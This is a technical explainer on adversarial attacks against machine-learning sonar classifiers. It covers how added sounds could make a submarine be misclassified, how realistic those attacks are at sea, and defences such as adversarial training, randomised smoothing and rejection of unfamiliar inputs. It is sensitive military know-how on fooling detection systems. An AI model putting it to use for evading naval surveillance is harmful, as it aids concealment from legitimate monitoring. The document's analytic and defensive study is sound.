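The network's input is in decibels, so the second change alters it 25 times as much as the first, although both require the same output from the emitter. The slope of the decibel curve is 100 times as steep at 0.01 as at 1. A search that follows slopes will therefore tend to alter the quiet parts of the spectrogram rather than the loud tone, provided the quiet parts have some effect on the network's classification.

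A jump of 20.8 dB at one frequency would appear as an obvious new line. The emitter can avoid this by dividing the power of a sound with amplitude 0.1 equally among 100 quiet frequencies, which adds an amplitude of 0.01 at each. If the added sound is in phase with the 0.01 already there, it doubles the amplitude and raises the level by 6 dB at all 100 frequencies. These changes are much harder to see in a noisy spectrogram, but their effects on the network's score can add up, as they did for the linear classifier.

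The 70 Hz example supports this explanation. The emitter could not play anything below 100 Hz, so it could hardly alter the submarine's tone, yet GoogLeNet's classification changed. The one visible difference the researchers point out is at about 1,150 Hz, far above the tone.

The explanation depends on the quiet frequencies actually being quiet. They are in this simulation, partly because the researchers made the noise in each frequency band proportional to the strength of the tone received there, so bands with little signal also have little noise. In the sea, however, there is noise at those frequencies whether or not a submarine is present.

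### Moving the emitter onto the submarine

The simulation concerns a separate emitter, but the same equations also describe a submarine that changes its own sound. If the emitter sits on the submarine, xᵢ and xₛ are the same point, B equals C, and the received sound becomes

s = YᵀC(f + g)

The detector now receives exactly what it would receive from a submarine whose signature was f + g instead of g. The equation is the same whether the extra sound comes from a loudspeaker on the hull or from the machinery inside, so searching for the best f is the same as searching for the most misleading small change to the signature.

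The researchers did not test a sound played from the submarine itself, but their layout comes close to it. In open water without echoes, distance only makes a sound reach a single hydrophone later and weaker, so the recording does not show where the sound started. The emitter was 7.9 metres closer to the detector than the submarine was, a difference of about 5 milliseconds in arrival time and, in a two-dimensional sea, about half a decibel in loudness. A submarine that played the same sound 5 milliseconds earlier and about 5% louder would have given the detector almost the same signal. The emitter also lay in the same direction as the submarine, as a loudspeaker on the hull would, so even an array of hydrophones at the detector's position could not have separated the two by direction.

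The equation also covers an older form of deception, quieting by cancellation. If f equals −g, the two sounds cancel and the detector picks up nothing. This takes as much sound power as the submarine emits. The adversarial sounds in the two examples needed a hundredth of that or less.

A submarine's machinery would restrict the choice of f much more than the simulation does. In the simulation, the search can set each of the 6,000 values separately, as long as the result stays within the frequency band. But a crew can change the speed of a pump or switch off a generator, which moves or removes a few tonals. A loudspeaker on the hull comes closer to the freedom the simulation allows.

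### The assumptions behind the result

*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* shows that suitable sounds exist under the following conditions:

- The adversary has the network's parameters and knows how the detector makes its spectrograms. This is white-box knowledge combined with physical access.
- The adversary knows the submarine's own sound for the whole second, including its phase.
- The adversary also knows the background noise. The researchers calculated a separate sound for each spectrogram, with that spectrogram's noise already in it.
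- The submarine, emitter and detector stay at fixed positions, and the adversary knows all three.
- Sound travels at the same speed everywhere, and no surface or seabed reflects it.
- The detector is a single hydrophone.
- The emitter reproduces the calculated sound perfectly.

Knowing the noise is a strong assumption, because the emitter has to play its sound while the noise is still arriving. According to PNNL, several digital attacks on speech recognisers also calculate a perturbation from a signal and then add it to the same signal. The Naval Postgraduate School researchers suggest looking for "universal perturbations" that work in any background noise. Others have found such perturbations for images, but only with logical access.

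The simulation of the hidden submarine also has a much simpler model of the water than acoustics researchers normally use. *UA-Bench*, which tests audio models on simulated underwater sound, relies on BELLHOP, a program that traces beams of sound through water. BELLHOP accounts for the surface and seabed, the depths of the source and receiver, the distance between them, and how the speed of sound changes with depth. The submarine simulation has only two dimensions and no surface or seabed, so it includes none of these depths.

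Even for this simple sea, the calculation is rough at higher frequencies. The researchers call their grid "fairly coarse", and its triangles have sides of about one metre. A common rule of thumb is to use around ten grid points per wavelength, which this grid provides only up to about 150 Hz. At 1,150 Hz the wavelength is 1.3 metres, barely longer than one side of a triangle. The simulation therefore probably distorts much of the emitter's sound. This hardly affects the search method, which works with any model in which sounds add up. But the sounds that fooled the networks were tailored to this grid, and they might arrive quite differently in real water.

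### A similar attack on side-scan sonar

Researchers have applied the same idea to active sonar. Side-scan sonar sends pulses to both sides of a vehicle and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes. In *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023) argued that existing attacks were designed for photographs and ignored how sonar images form. Their attack uses a model of a rough surface that scatters sound in all directions. In its usual form, the model calculates the brightness of a patch of seabed from the strength and angle of the incoming sound and how well the patch reflects it.

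The attack breaks an image down into three such parameters, calculates how the network's loss changes with each one, adjusts them slightly, and rebuilds the image. On a dataset with three classes, a one-step version reduced the ResNet-101 network's accuracy to 7.31%, and a multi-step version reduced it to 0%. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded about 97% of the time.

Both attacks use a physical model to turn the adversary's choices into the network's input, which limits the search to inputs the model could produce. The submarine simulation produces a sound that someone could in principle play, while the side-scan attack produces a set of altered reflections that would require an adversary to reshape or resurface whatever the sonar is imaging. The side-scan attack makes altered images more plausible, but it offers little evidence about passive sonar or a submarine's own noise.

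In their survey, Aubard and colleagues count only four papers on adversarial attacks against sonar. Three, including the one by Ma and colleagues, concern sonar images, and the fourth is the spectrogram study by Feng and colleagues. The four do not include the Naval Postgraduate School simulation.

### Publication and follow-up work

The researchers released their paper as a preprint on 27 February 2024, in the format of the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*. Bassett (2024) listed it as under review in an October curriculum vitae. In May 2025, the preprint's public record still showed only the original version and no journal reference.

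The simulation is part of a larger research programme. The curriculum vitae lists a $648,000 grant from the US Office of Naval Research, which Bassett held with Austin and Johannes Royset from 2023 to 2025, for work on physical access to autonomous systems, including manipulation and robustness. Bassett also supervised two related theses in 2023. Van Dellen's thesis, on calculating adversarial perturbations under physical access, won a US Navy award for operations research. The other, by Navy captain Dylan Hyde, is *Disguising Underwater Signals with PDE Constrained Optimization*, whose title refers to the same technique of searching for a sound that obeys the wave equation.

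## Judging whether the attack would work at sea

The emitter in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* fooled the networks almost every time, but the adversary knew the model, the noise and the position of everything in the water. A submarine crew would have few of these advantages, and none of the experiments described so far took place at sea. An assessor therefore has to look for evidence of what happens when each of the simulation's assumptions fails.

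### RAND's feasibility study

RAND, an American research organisation, has assessed whether adversarial attacks would work against military AI on land. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagine that one side, Blue, uses AI to search for a valuable object that the other side, Red, wants to hide. They recommend asking whether Red wants to interfere with the system at all, what Red could plausibly do to its output, what that would cost Red, and what Blue could do about it and at what cost.

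Their field test shows that an attack that works on a computer can fail in the real world. They used full knowledge of three detection models to calculate colourful patterns meant to hide a Jeep from them. When they added the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. They then fixed printed patterns to a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patterns disrupted detection at low altitude, but above about 100 feet they were no longer clear in the footage and the effect disappeared. The researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

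Distance probably weakens an acoustic perturbation too, because its faint parts fall below the background noise. The simulated hydrophone was only 79 metres from the submarine.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a sophisticated attack on sound, Carlini and Wagner's, with crude ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack adds faint static that makes a speech recogniser output a phrase of the attacker's choice. In one example, the recogniser transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although the altered recording sounded no different from the original. The researchers then measured how well a different program could identify 100 Mandarin speakers from recordings altered in four ways.

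| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

This comparison understates how well the sophisticated attack can work, because the researchers calculated it against a program that transcribes speech but tested it on one that identifies speakers. The 70% therefore measures how well the attack transfers to another task. The researchers confirmed that it could succeed every time against the kind of program it was designed for. The crude changes were also easy to tell apart from normal recordings in a statistical plot, while the Carlini-Wagner recordings were much harder to pick out.

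The comparison with simpler methods is still worth copying. A submarine crew can already slow down, switch off machinery or keep its distance. A perturbation is useful only if it achieves something these methods do not, such as letting the submarine pass a sensor at a speed too high for it to stay quiet.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their evidence supports this better for images than for sound. They acknowledge that attacks on speech systems were approaching practical use. One attack they cite succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through a loudspeaker, though typically in a quiet room with the microphone close by. The study's latest references are from 2022, so later attacks may have made its assessment out of date.

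Their work also suggests asking how long a deception has to last. If a pattern fools a video system on 99% of frames and the errors are independent, a system running at 30 frames a second will recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. A sonar classifier like that of Xie and colleagues produces a new classification every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour. With the same 99% success rate, the chance of at least one correct classification in an hour is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. The real chance is probably lower, because the errors are not independent when every piece of audio contains the same machinery noise and the same added sound. Still, a submarine might need hours to pass a sensor, and the simulated attack had to work for only one second.

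### An unknown model

A crew that does not have the enemy's classifier must calculate its perturbation on a substitute and hope that it also fools the real one. Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes as the attacker loses each piece of knowledge. They used the fast gradient sign method against a small network that classified ordinary photographs with 73% accuracy.

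| What Red knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Red's ignorance weakened the attack by only ten percentage points. When the researchers also blurred the stand-in's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack was 20%. But the stand-in and the target were both convolutional networks that took photographs as input, and the researchers suspect the photographs were so alike that the two networks became very similar.

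Sound classifiers can differ more than that, since some take a spectrogram and others take the waveform directly. Tian, Long and colleagues, in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (2025), tested whether a perturbation calculated for one kind of model fools the other. They used one-second recordings that all the models classified correctly, and allowed only a very small change to each value of the waveform. The table shows the share of city-noise recordings that each attack caused the models to mislabel.

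| Model used to calculate the perturbation | Success against the waveform model | Success against the spectrogram model |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 96.0% | 19.0% |
| Spectrogram | 23.7% | 88.6% |
| Both, with equal weight | 96.1% | 73.8% |
| Both, with adjusted weights | 96.6% | 89.8% |

An adversary who guesses wrong about the kind of input the classifier uses loses most of the attack's effect. To avoid this, the researchers look for one change that misleads both kinds of model. When the models are weighted equally, the waveform model tends to dominate the search, so their program keeps adjusting the weights to stop either one from dominating.

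The last row gives success rates on the two models used in the calculation, so it overstates how well the remedy would work against an unknown classifier. When the study tested the perturbations on ten other models, the average success rate was about 37% on the five that took waveforms and 39% on the five that took spectrograms. Rates for individual models ranged from 6%, on a network trained to resist attacks, to 69%, on a larger version of one of the networks used in the calculation. Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison on ShipsEar, where adjusting the weights also improved transfer.

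The attack would probably work less well at sea than it did in the study. The researchers added the perturbations directly to the data, so the perturbations never had to travel through water. They also used public datasets, while a navy trains its classifier on secret recordings. The results do suggest that secrecy only partly protects a classifier, since more than a third of the perturbations worked on models the attacker had never used.

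### Unknown noise and an unknown path

The simulation tailored each sound to one recording and its noise. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) calls this an individual attack. At sea, an adversary would need something closer to a universal attack, which uses a single perturbation for a whole dataset.

Researchers have approached this problem in work on speech. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) aims to protect people's privacy by making speech recognisers transcribe their speech incorrectly. A room's echoes distort any sound a loudspeaker plays, so the method calculates the perturbation's average effect over random noise and 615 measured room responses, which describe how sound travels from a source to a microphone in different places. The resulting sound should work in many rooms, though it is not perfect for any one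 of them.

This robustness can make a sound less effective in any one condition. Suppose an added sound must raise a classifier's loss by 3 to change its answer, and can reach the sonar by either of two equally likely paths. Sound A raises the loss by 4 on the first path and 0 on the second, so it works half the time. Sound B raises the loss by 2.5 on both paths, so it never works, even though its average is higher. B would have to be louder to work on both. In general, a single sound made for all conditions can never do better in any one of them than the best sound of the same strength made for that condition.

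Some studies of universal perturbations still leave much of the environment fixed. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) varies the speech but keeps the background noise and the room the same, which the researchers describe as the best case for the attacker. The equivalent at sea would be a submarine that changes its own sound while the sea around it stays the same.

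The sea's equivalent of a room response changes as the submarine moves, because the delay of each echo depends on the vessel's position. Domingos and colleagues give the formula for a single echo from the surface, an effect known as Lloyd's mirror:

p = e^(ikR₁)/R₁ − e^(ikR₂)/R₂

Here p is the pressure at the hydrophone, R₁ and R₂ are the lengths of the direct and reflected paths, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. The exponential terms give each wave's position in its cycle. The sign is negative because the surface inverts the wave when it reflects it.

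A 300 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 5.1 metres in water. If a submarine is 100 metres down and a hydrophone is 145 metres down, then at a horizontal distance of about 1,020 metres, sound reflected from the surface travels 28 metres, or 5.5 wavelengths, farther than sound travelling directly. The reflection also inverts the wave, so the two waves arrive in step and reinforce each other. At about 1,130 metres, the difference is 25.4 metres, or 5 wavelengths, and they almost cancel. A submarine moving at 5 metres per second covers the distance between these two points in a little over 20 seconds. At 1,150 Hz, the change from reinforcement to cancellation takes only about 5 seconds. The seabed, surface waves and layers of water at different temperatures complicate the pattern further.

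Multipath affects a loudspeaker on the hull less than one on a separate vehicle. If the added sound and the submarine's own sound leave from the same point, the water strengthens or weakens both equally at each frequency. The perturbation then changes the spectrogram by the same number of decibels at every range, unless fading pushes it below the background noise. But the spectrogram of the submarine's own sound still varies with range, so a perturbation that fooled the network at 1,020 metres might not fool it at 1,130.

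### When phase matters

At 300 Hz, an error of 1.3 metres in path length shifts a sound by a quarter of a cycle. Only an error in the difference between two path lengths matters, because two sounds delayed equally still combine in the same way. The harm depends on how loud the added sound is compared with other sound arriving at the same frequency.

| Existing amplitude | Added amplitude | In step | A quarter cycle out | Half a cycle out |
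|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.8 dB | +0.04 dB | −0.9 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | +6 dB | +3 dB | Complete cancellation |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | +20.8 dB | +20.0 dB | +19.1 dB |

In the first row, the added sound is much fainter than the tonal, and an error of 1.3 metres removes nearly all of its effect. An error twice as large reverses the effect. In the second row, the two sounds are equally loud, and if their relative phase is random, the power doubles on average, a rise of 3 dB instead of the 6 dB they would produce in phase. In the third row, the added sound is much louder than the existing sound at that frequency, so its phase hardly matters.

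The tolerance shrinks as the frequency rises. In a quarter cycle, sound travels about 13 metres at 30 Hz but only 33 centimetres at 1,150 Hz. Even mounting the loudspeaker on the hull doesn't avoid the problem, because a submarine is long and its noise comes from several places. If the loudspeaker is 20 metres in front of a noisy pump, its sound has a 20-metre lead, or nearly four cycles at 300 Hz, for a listener straight ahead, but no lead for a listener directly to one side.

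An adversary who does not know the path can therefore rely only on sounds that stand out at their own frequency, which are also the sounds a listener is most likely to notice.

### Several hydrophones

The simulation's single hydrophone could not tell where a sound came from. Two hydrophones can, because a sound from one side reaches the nearer one first. For hydrophones a distance d apart, the delay is

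Δt = (d × sin θ) / c

where θ is the angle between the sound's direction and straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound. With hydrophones 10 metres apart and a sound from 30 degrees to one side, the delay is 10 × 0.5 / 1,525, or about 3.3 milliseconds.

A longer array is better able to separate the emitter from the submarine. As a rule of thumb, an array can distinguish two directions if the angle between them, in radians, exceeds the wavelength divided by the array's length. For a 50-metre array at 300 Hz, this is about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. If the submarine is a kilometre away and the emitter is 8 metres to one side of it, the angle between them is less than half a degree, so the array would receive the two as one source. A vehicle 500 metres to one side would differ by 27 degrees, and the array could analyse the submarine's sound almost separately.

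A second listening position can defeat the deception even when neither array separates the two sources. In the simulation, the emitter was 7.9 metres closer to the hydrophone than the submarine was. A distant hydrophone at right angles to that line would be about equally far from both. The relative timing of the two sounds would differ between the hydrophones by about one and a half cycles at 300 Hz, so the second would receive a mixture that the perturbation was not designed for. If one classifier then reports a submarine and the other a cargo ship, the disagreement is a reason to look more closely.

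Bearings taken from two positions also locate the source, at the point where they cross. The interference pattern can help to estimate its depth, and an estimate of 100 metres would reveal that the source was not a cargo ship. Domingos and colleagues note that biologists use Lloyd's mirror in this way to work out how deep whales are calling, and that the method requires knowing where the receiver is and which frequencies to expect.

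Reflections make recognition with arrays less reliable because they spread a sound out in time and direction, according to *A Multi-task Learning Balanced Attention Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2025). An adversary might also attack the direction-finding if a neural network does it. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025) presents universal sounds that disturb a system for locating drones with an array of sensors, and the attacker gained little from optimising the position of the source. The study suggests that learned direction-finding can be vulnerable, but it is two-dimensional, with simple noise and a single stationary attacker, so it doesn't show whether such an attack would work at sea.

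### What the added sound gives away

A perturbation that fools the classifier may still help someone else find the submarine. In the earlier example with invented figures, the submarine had a source level of 120 dB and was 5 dB above the background at the listener's array. An added sound would need a source level of 115 dB to match the background there. It would have 32% of the submarine's own sound power and raise the total by 10 × log₁₀(1.32), or 1.2 dB. If sound power falls with the square of the distance, a detector that responds only to loudness could pick up the submarine from about 15% farther away, over an area about 32% larger.

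The increase may matter more at particular frequencies, because a simple detector can compare each frequency with its neighbours and flag any that stand out, without classifying anything. A sound added at a quiet frequency to mislead a network is the kind of change such a detector is designed to detect, especially if it lasts for minutes. An enemy hydrophone could also be much closer than the crew assumed, and at a tenth of the distance it would receive a hundred times the power.

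Adding sound makes most sense when a submarine is likely to be heard anyway and the only concern is that the listener will recognise it. A submarine that nobody has detected yet is usually better off staying silent. Using a separate vehicle to make the extra sound moves it away from the submarine, but a careful listener can still tell from it that something is there.

If the listening side discovers that it was deceived, it can record the sound, add it to the training data and update the classifier, and the perturbation may then stop working. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with metal reflectors placed over vehicles in simulated radar images. The reflectors reduced a model's recognition score from 57% to 32%, but retraining on images that contained them brought it back to 56%.

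### Whether the operator would notice

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 contacts, of which 5 are submarines. It detects 95% of submarines and raises a false alarm for 2% of everything else. The expected number of alerts is

5 × 0.95 + 995 × 0.02 = 4.75 + 19.9 ≈ 25

If a perturbation reduces detection to 40%, this becomes

5 × 0.40 + 995 × 0.02 = 2 + 19.9 ≈ 22

The classifier now misses three of the five submarines, but the operator receives about three fewer alerts. False alarms alone typically vary by four or five from one batch of 1,000 contacts to the next, so the drop would not look unusual. Even an operator who knew the normal alert rate exactly would need around ten batches to be fairly confident that it had fallen. Calmer weather that reduced the false alarm rate from 2% to 1.7% would lower the number of alerts by the same amount.

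If the operator investigates every alert, the number of confirmed submarines falls from about five to two, which is a clearer sign. But nobody knows how many submarines were there, so the operator could reasonably conclude that the others had left the area.

Listening to a sample of the contacts that raised no alert would help, though slowly. In the example, 3 missed submarines are hidden among about 978 such contacts. If the operator checks 50 at random, the sample has about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three. The operator would have to check about 200 for an even chance. The operator would also have to recognise the submarine on hearing it.

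Zhang and colleagues describe the same difficulty. A software update might take hours to deploy and retraining people might take weeks, but the time needed to discover an attack depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical warnings. False alarms are easier to deal with because people notice them and can use them as examples for retraining.

### Combining different sensors

Combining sonar with other kinds of sensor might expose a false sound, because an emitter that fools a sonar classifier does not affect a magnetometer. Zhang and colleagues expect combined sensors to defeat most attacks of the kind they studied, since each attack works on only one type of sensor, but they did not test such a system. In 2026, *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* still lists cross-checks between acoustic, optical and magnetic sensors as a research gap.

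In August 2025, a team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a design for an AI system that detects submarines by combining data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the sea's temperature and salinity. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reported that only one submarine in 20 would be likely to escape. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) adds that this figure comes from computer simulations, and that the system can reportedly adapt to zigzag manoeuvres, decoys and drones.

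Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could improve submarine hunting by analysing data from many sensors, but that the complex underwater environment makes such systems hard to put into practice. He considers a fully networked, AI-controlled system an optimistic goal for now. A success rate from a simulation also depends on how well the simulated sea and submarine match real ones. A 95% detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, which DW does not give.

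The system may also have few independent ways to detect a false sound, despite its many sensors. Sonar buoys and underwater sensors mostly pick up the same sound. Temperature and salinity readings help predict how sound travels but do not reveal a submarine, and radar can hardly detect one that stays well below the surface. Buoys in different places would help, for the reasons described above.

Experts disagree about how much non-acoustic sensors will improve submarine detection. David Stupples, a professor at City St George's, University of London, expects networks of sensors to locate submarines in real time, perhaps by the 2030s. These could include satellites that detect ripples on the surface and quantum magnetometers that could in theory sense a steel hull tens of kilometres away. But he calls this technically ambitious and expects quieter submarine designs and decoy drones in response.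 In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real improvement in detection, and that even this is gradual.

If Sanchez is right, a false sound will often go unchallenged because no other sensor will have detected the submarine. New equipment could change that. *China’s test flight of a giant coil array* (Chen, 2026) describes an airborne electromagnetic detector meant for hunting submarines, but a test flight alone does not prove that it can find one. In *Mike Horowitz Testimony* (2026), given to a US congressional commission, Horowitz judged that China wants to challenge American undersea power with new technology but cannot yet do so, and stressed that the public evidence is limited.

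The benefit also depends on how the system combines its sensors' outputs. Suppose passive sonar detects 95% of submarines, two other kinds of sensor detect 10% each, and their errors are independent. The table compares a rule that raises an alert only if at least two of the three sensors detect a submarine with a rule that needs only one detection.

| Detection by sonar alone | Two of three must agree | Any one is enough |
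|---|---|---|
| 95%, without deception | 18% | 96% |
| 40%, with deception | 8% | 51% |

A majority vote detects fewer submarines than sonar alone, because the two weak sensors usually both miss a submarine that sonar detects. The more lenient rule, which accepts a detection from any one sensor, recovers only 11 of the 55 percentage points lost to the deception. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 2%, this rule also raises false alarms per 1,000 contacts from about 20 to 59. If the other two sensors each detected half of all submarines, the lenient rule would find 85% under deception, so the result depends mainly on how good the independent sensors are.

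A combined system can also fail without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but it changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. The researchers recommend that a system keep tracking an object even when its label changes. A sonar system built that way would keep tracking a contact it labelled first a submarine and then a cargo ship, and the change of label could prompt an operator to listen.

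## Making a classifier harder to fool and checking the repair

If an attack test shows that small changes can fool a classifier, a navy can train the network differently or add a check on its outputs. Either repair uses computing time, lowers accuracy or takes up operators' attention. A repair can appear to work only because the second test was weaker than the first. For example, Feng and colleagues' cepstral coefficients helped against small perturbations but not large ones. Most published evidence on repairs comes from photographs, sonar images and radio signals rather than ship noise.

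### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from altered recordings that carry their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that increases the loss the most. The outer part then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered recordings. The computer has to repeat the attack throughout training because each adjustment can create new weaknesses.

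With 65,536 weights averaging 0.001 and ε at 0.06, an adversary could lower the linear classifier's score by 3.93. If the classifier used only 1,000 of the values, with an average weight of 0.01, the adversary could lower the score by only 0.06 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.6. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong cues, such as a prominent tonal, over thousands of faint ones.

The faint cues may have been useful on unaltered recordings, so accuracy on those recordings tends to fall. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, measured this effect on photographs, using networks of two sizes. In both networks, giving more weight to robustness raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered images.

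Training also takes longer. If the inner attack uses ten steps, each adjustment needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. A ship classifier that normally trains in 28 minutes would then take about five hours.

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) applied a simplified form of adversarial training to side-scan sonar. Their network detects harbour walls in images from a small underwater vehicle. They used projected gradient descent to brighten or darken each pixel by up to a fraction ε of its value, so that the network would miss an object or change its label. For each object, they narrowed down the smallest ε at which the attack worked. They then trained the network for another 15 rounds on 1,017 of the altered images.

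The average change the network could tolerate rose from 1.07% to 1.57% of a pixel's value. The table shows what happened on ordinary images.

| Images | Objects found before | Objects found after | False detections before | False detections after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same survey as the training data | 82% | 54% | 76 | 15 |
| Vehicle at the surface in wind | 59% | 37% | 28 | 0 |
| Stormy weather | 74% | 53% | 143 | 32 |

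Aubard and colleagues consider the retrained network more reliable because it raises fewer false alarms. A navy searching for submarines might disagree, since the network now misses 46% of the objects in the easiest images, up from 18%. Part of the change may be due to the network giving lower confidence scores, so that fewer detections reach the alert threshold. Average precision, which summarises performance across all alert thresholds, rose slightly in the easiest images, from 0.64 to 0.68, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost detections. The researchers did not test whether the network would still be harder to fool at a lower threshold.

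The test may also overstate the gain in robustness, because it covers only objects that the network detects. Suppose three objects tolerate changes of 0.2%, 1.0% and 2.0%, an average of 1.07%. If the network stops detecting the first object after retraining, the average rises to 1.5%, although the other two are no harder to attack. A fairer comparison would use the same objects before and after retraining and count any that the network no longer detects as having a tolerance of zero.

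Training against one kind of attack may not help against another. The researchers also retrained the network on 151 images with a conspicuous patch over each object. This version tolerated an average change of 0.98% in the attack on all pixels, slightly less than the original network, though its median was higher.

Military researchers also use adversarial training with other sensors. *MFA-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a system that helps anti-ship missiles tell ships from decoys by radar, infrared and radio emissions. The paper reports a score of 0.8531 on an index that combines accuracy, resistance to interference and speed. A single index can hide a trade-off like the one in ROSAR, where the network became harder to fool but found fewer objects.

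### Smoothness penalties

A smoothness penalty discourages the network from changing its answer when the input changes slightly. In their 2023 experiment with random noise, Xie and colleagues made a noisy copy of each ship recording and minimised

L = L_CE + α × [KL(p‖p̃) + KL(p̃‖p)]

L_CE is the usual loss on the original recording, and p and p̃ are the network's probabilities for the original and the noisy copy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Setting the weight α to 2 worked well.

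Suppose there are two possible classes and the network gives "tug" 90% on the original recording. The usual loss is 0.11. The penalty is less than 0.01 if the noisy copy gets 88%, but about 1.07 if it gets only 60%. That larger penalty is ten times the usual loss, so training will mainly reduce the gap between the two predictions.

With mel-spectrograms, the penalty raised accuracy on ShipsEar from 77.1% to 82.8%, and on DeepShip from 74.9% to 77.1%. Adding the same noisy copies as ordinary training examples raised ShipsEar accuracy only to 77.7%. Xie and colleagues think unrealistic artificial noise does less harm with the penalty, because the network doesn't have to learn a label from the noisy copy. Training on ShipsEar took 47.6 minutes instead of 27.6.

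These gains are in ordinary accuracy, and the researchers did not test the network against attacks. Because random noise seldom points in the most harmful direction, a network can be very smooth on average and still have a few directions in which its output changes abruptly. An engineer could calculate the penalty on a change found by an attack instead of on random noise, but this would require most of the extra computation that adversarial training does.

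### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each and runs the network on all of them. Its answer is the class the network chooses most often.

If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every value, and the network chooses the top class for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, the answer is safe from any change shorter than

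R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With noise of 0.25 and a lower bound of 99% for p, R is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The guarantee holds because moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers lie in the direction of the shift, a shift of 0.25 still leaves at least 91% of the copies in the top class, and 0.50 leaves at least 63%. The share cannot fall to 50% until the shift reaches 0.58.

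The system has to estimate p by sampling. If the network gives the same answer for 688 noisy copies in a row, an engineer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99%, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is about 0.001. More copies help only a little, since even 100,000 in agreement would give a radius of only about 0.95.

Such a radius is tiny for a spectrogram. A change of 0.06 to each of 65,536 values, the largest in Feng and colleagues' tests, has a length of

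0.06 × √65,536 = 0.06 × 256 = 15.4

A change of 15.4 is 26 times the guaranteed radius. If an adversary changes every value equally, the guarantee covers changes of only 0.0023 per value, less than a quarter of the smallest change in those tests. The classifier might still withstand a change of 15.4, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Extending the radius to 15.4 with the same 99% would require noise with a standard deviation of 6.6. The spectrograms for the convolutional networks had a standard deviation of 1, so the noise would hide most of what distinguishes one ship from another.

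A guarantee on spectrogram values also does not translate into a fixed limit on the loudness of sounds added in the water, because the spectrogram uses decibels. If, as before, one unit in the rescaled spectrogram equals 10 dB, a radius of 0.58 allows a single value to change by 5.8 dB. In the earlier example, a faint added sound raised a loud tonal by 0.8 dB, which is within that limit, but raised a quiet frequency by 20.8 dB, which is far outside it. The guarantee also covers many spectrograms that no sound could produce.

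An engineer could instead add the noise to the waveform, before the system calculates the spectrogram. The guarantee would then cover any added sound whose total energy at the hydrophone is below a limit, which is closer to what a navy wants to know. But a five-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 values. If their standard deviation is 1, the recording's length as a vector is √80,000, or about 283, and a radius of 0.58 is only 0.2% of that. The guarantee would cover only added sounds at least 54 dB weaker than the recording. In the two examples from the Naval Postgraduate School simulation, sounds about 20 and 26 dB weaker than the submarine's fooled the networks.

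Neither version covers an echo or a change of speed, which alter a recording far more. A certificate also applies to wrong answers. If the classifier already labels a submarine as a cargo ship, smoothing may only prove that this label is stable.

### Rejecting unfamiliar sounds

A system can also withhold its label and send the recording to an operator. The simplest rule does this when the most likely label has a probability below a threshold, such as 90%. This catches low-confidence errors, but an adversary can aim for a high-confidence one. In both examples from the simulated attack, the network gave the wrong label a probability of 99.99%, so the rule would have accepted it.

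Another approach is to examine the network's features, the numbers it calculates before choosing a class. The system rejects a new recording if its features are too far from those of the training recordings. Engineers can set the distance limit so that the system accepts, for example, 95% of known vessels' recordings. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* applies rejection to altered radio signals.

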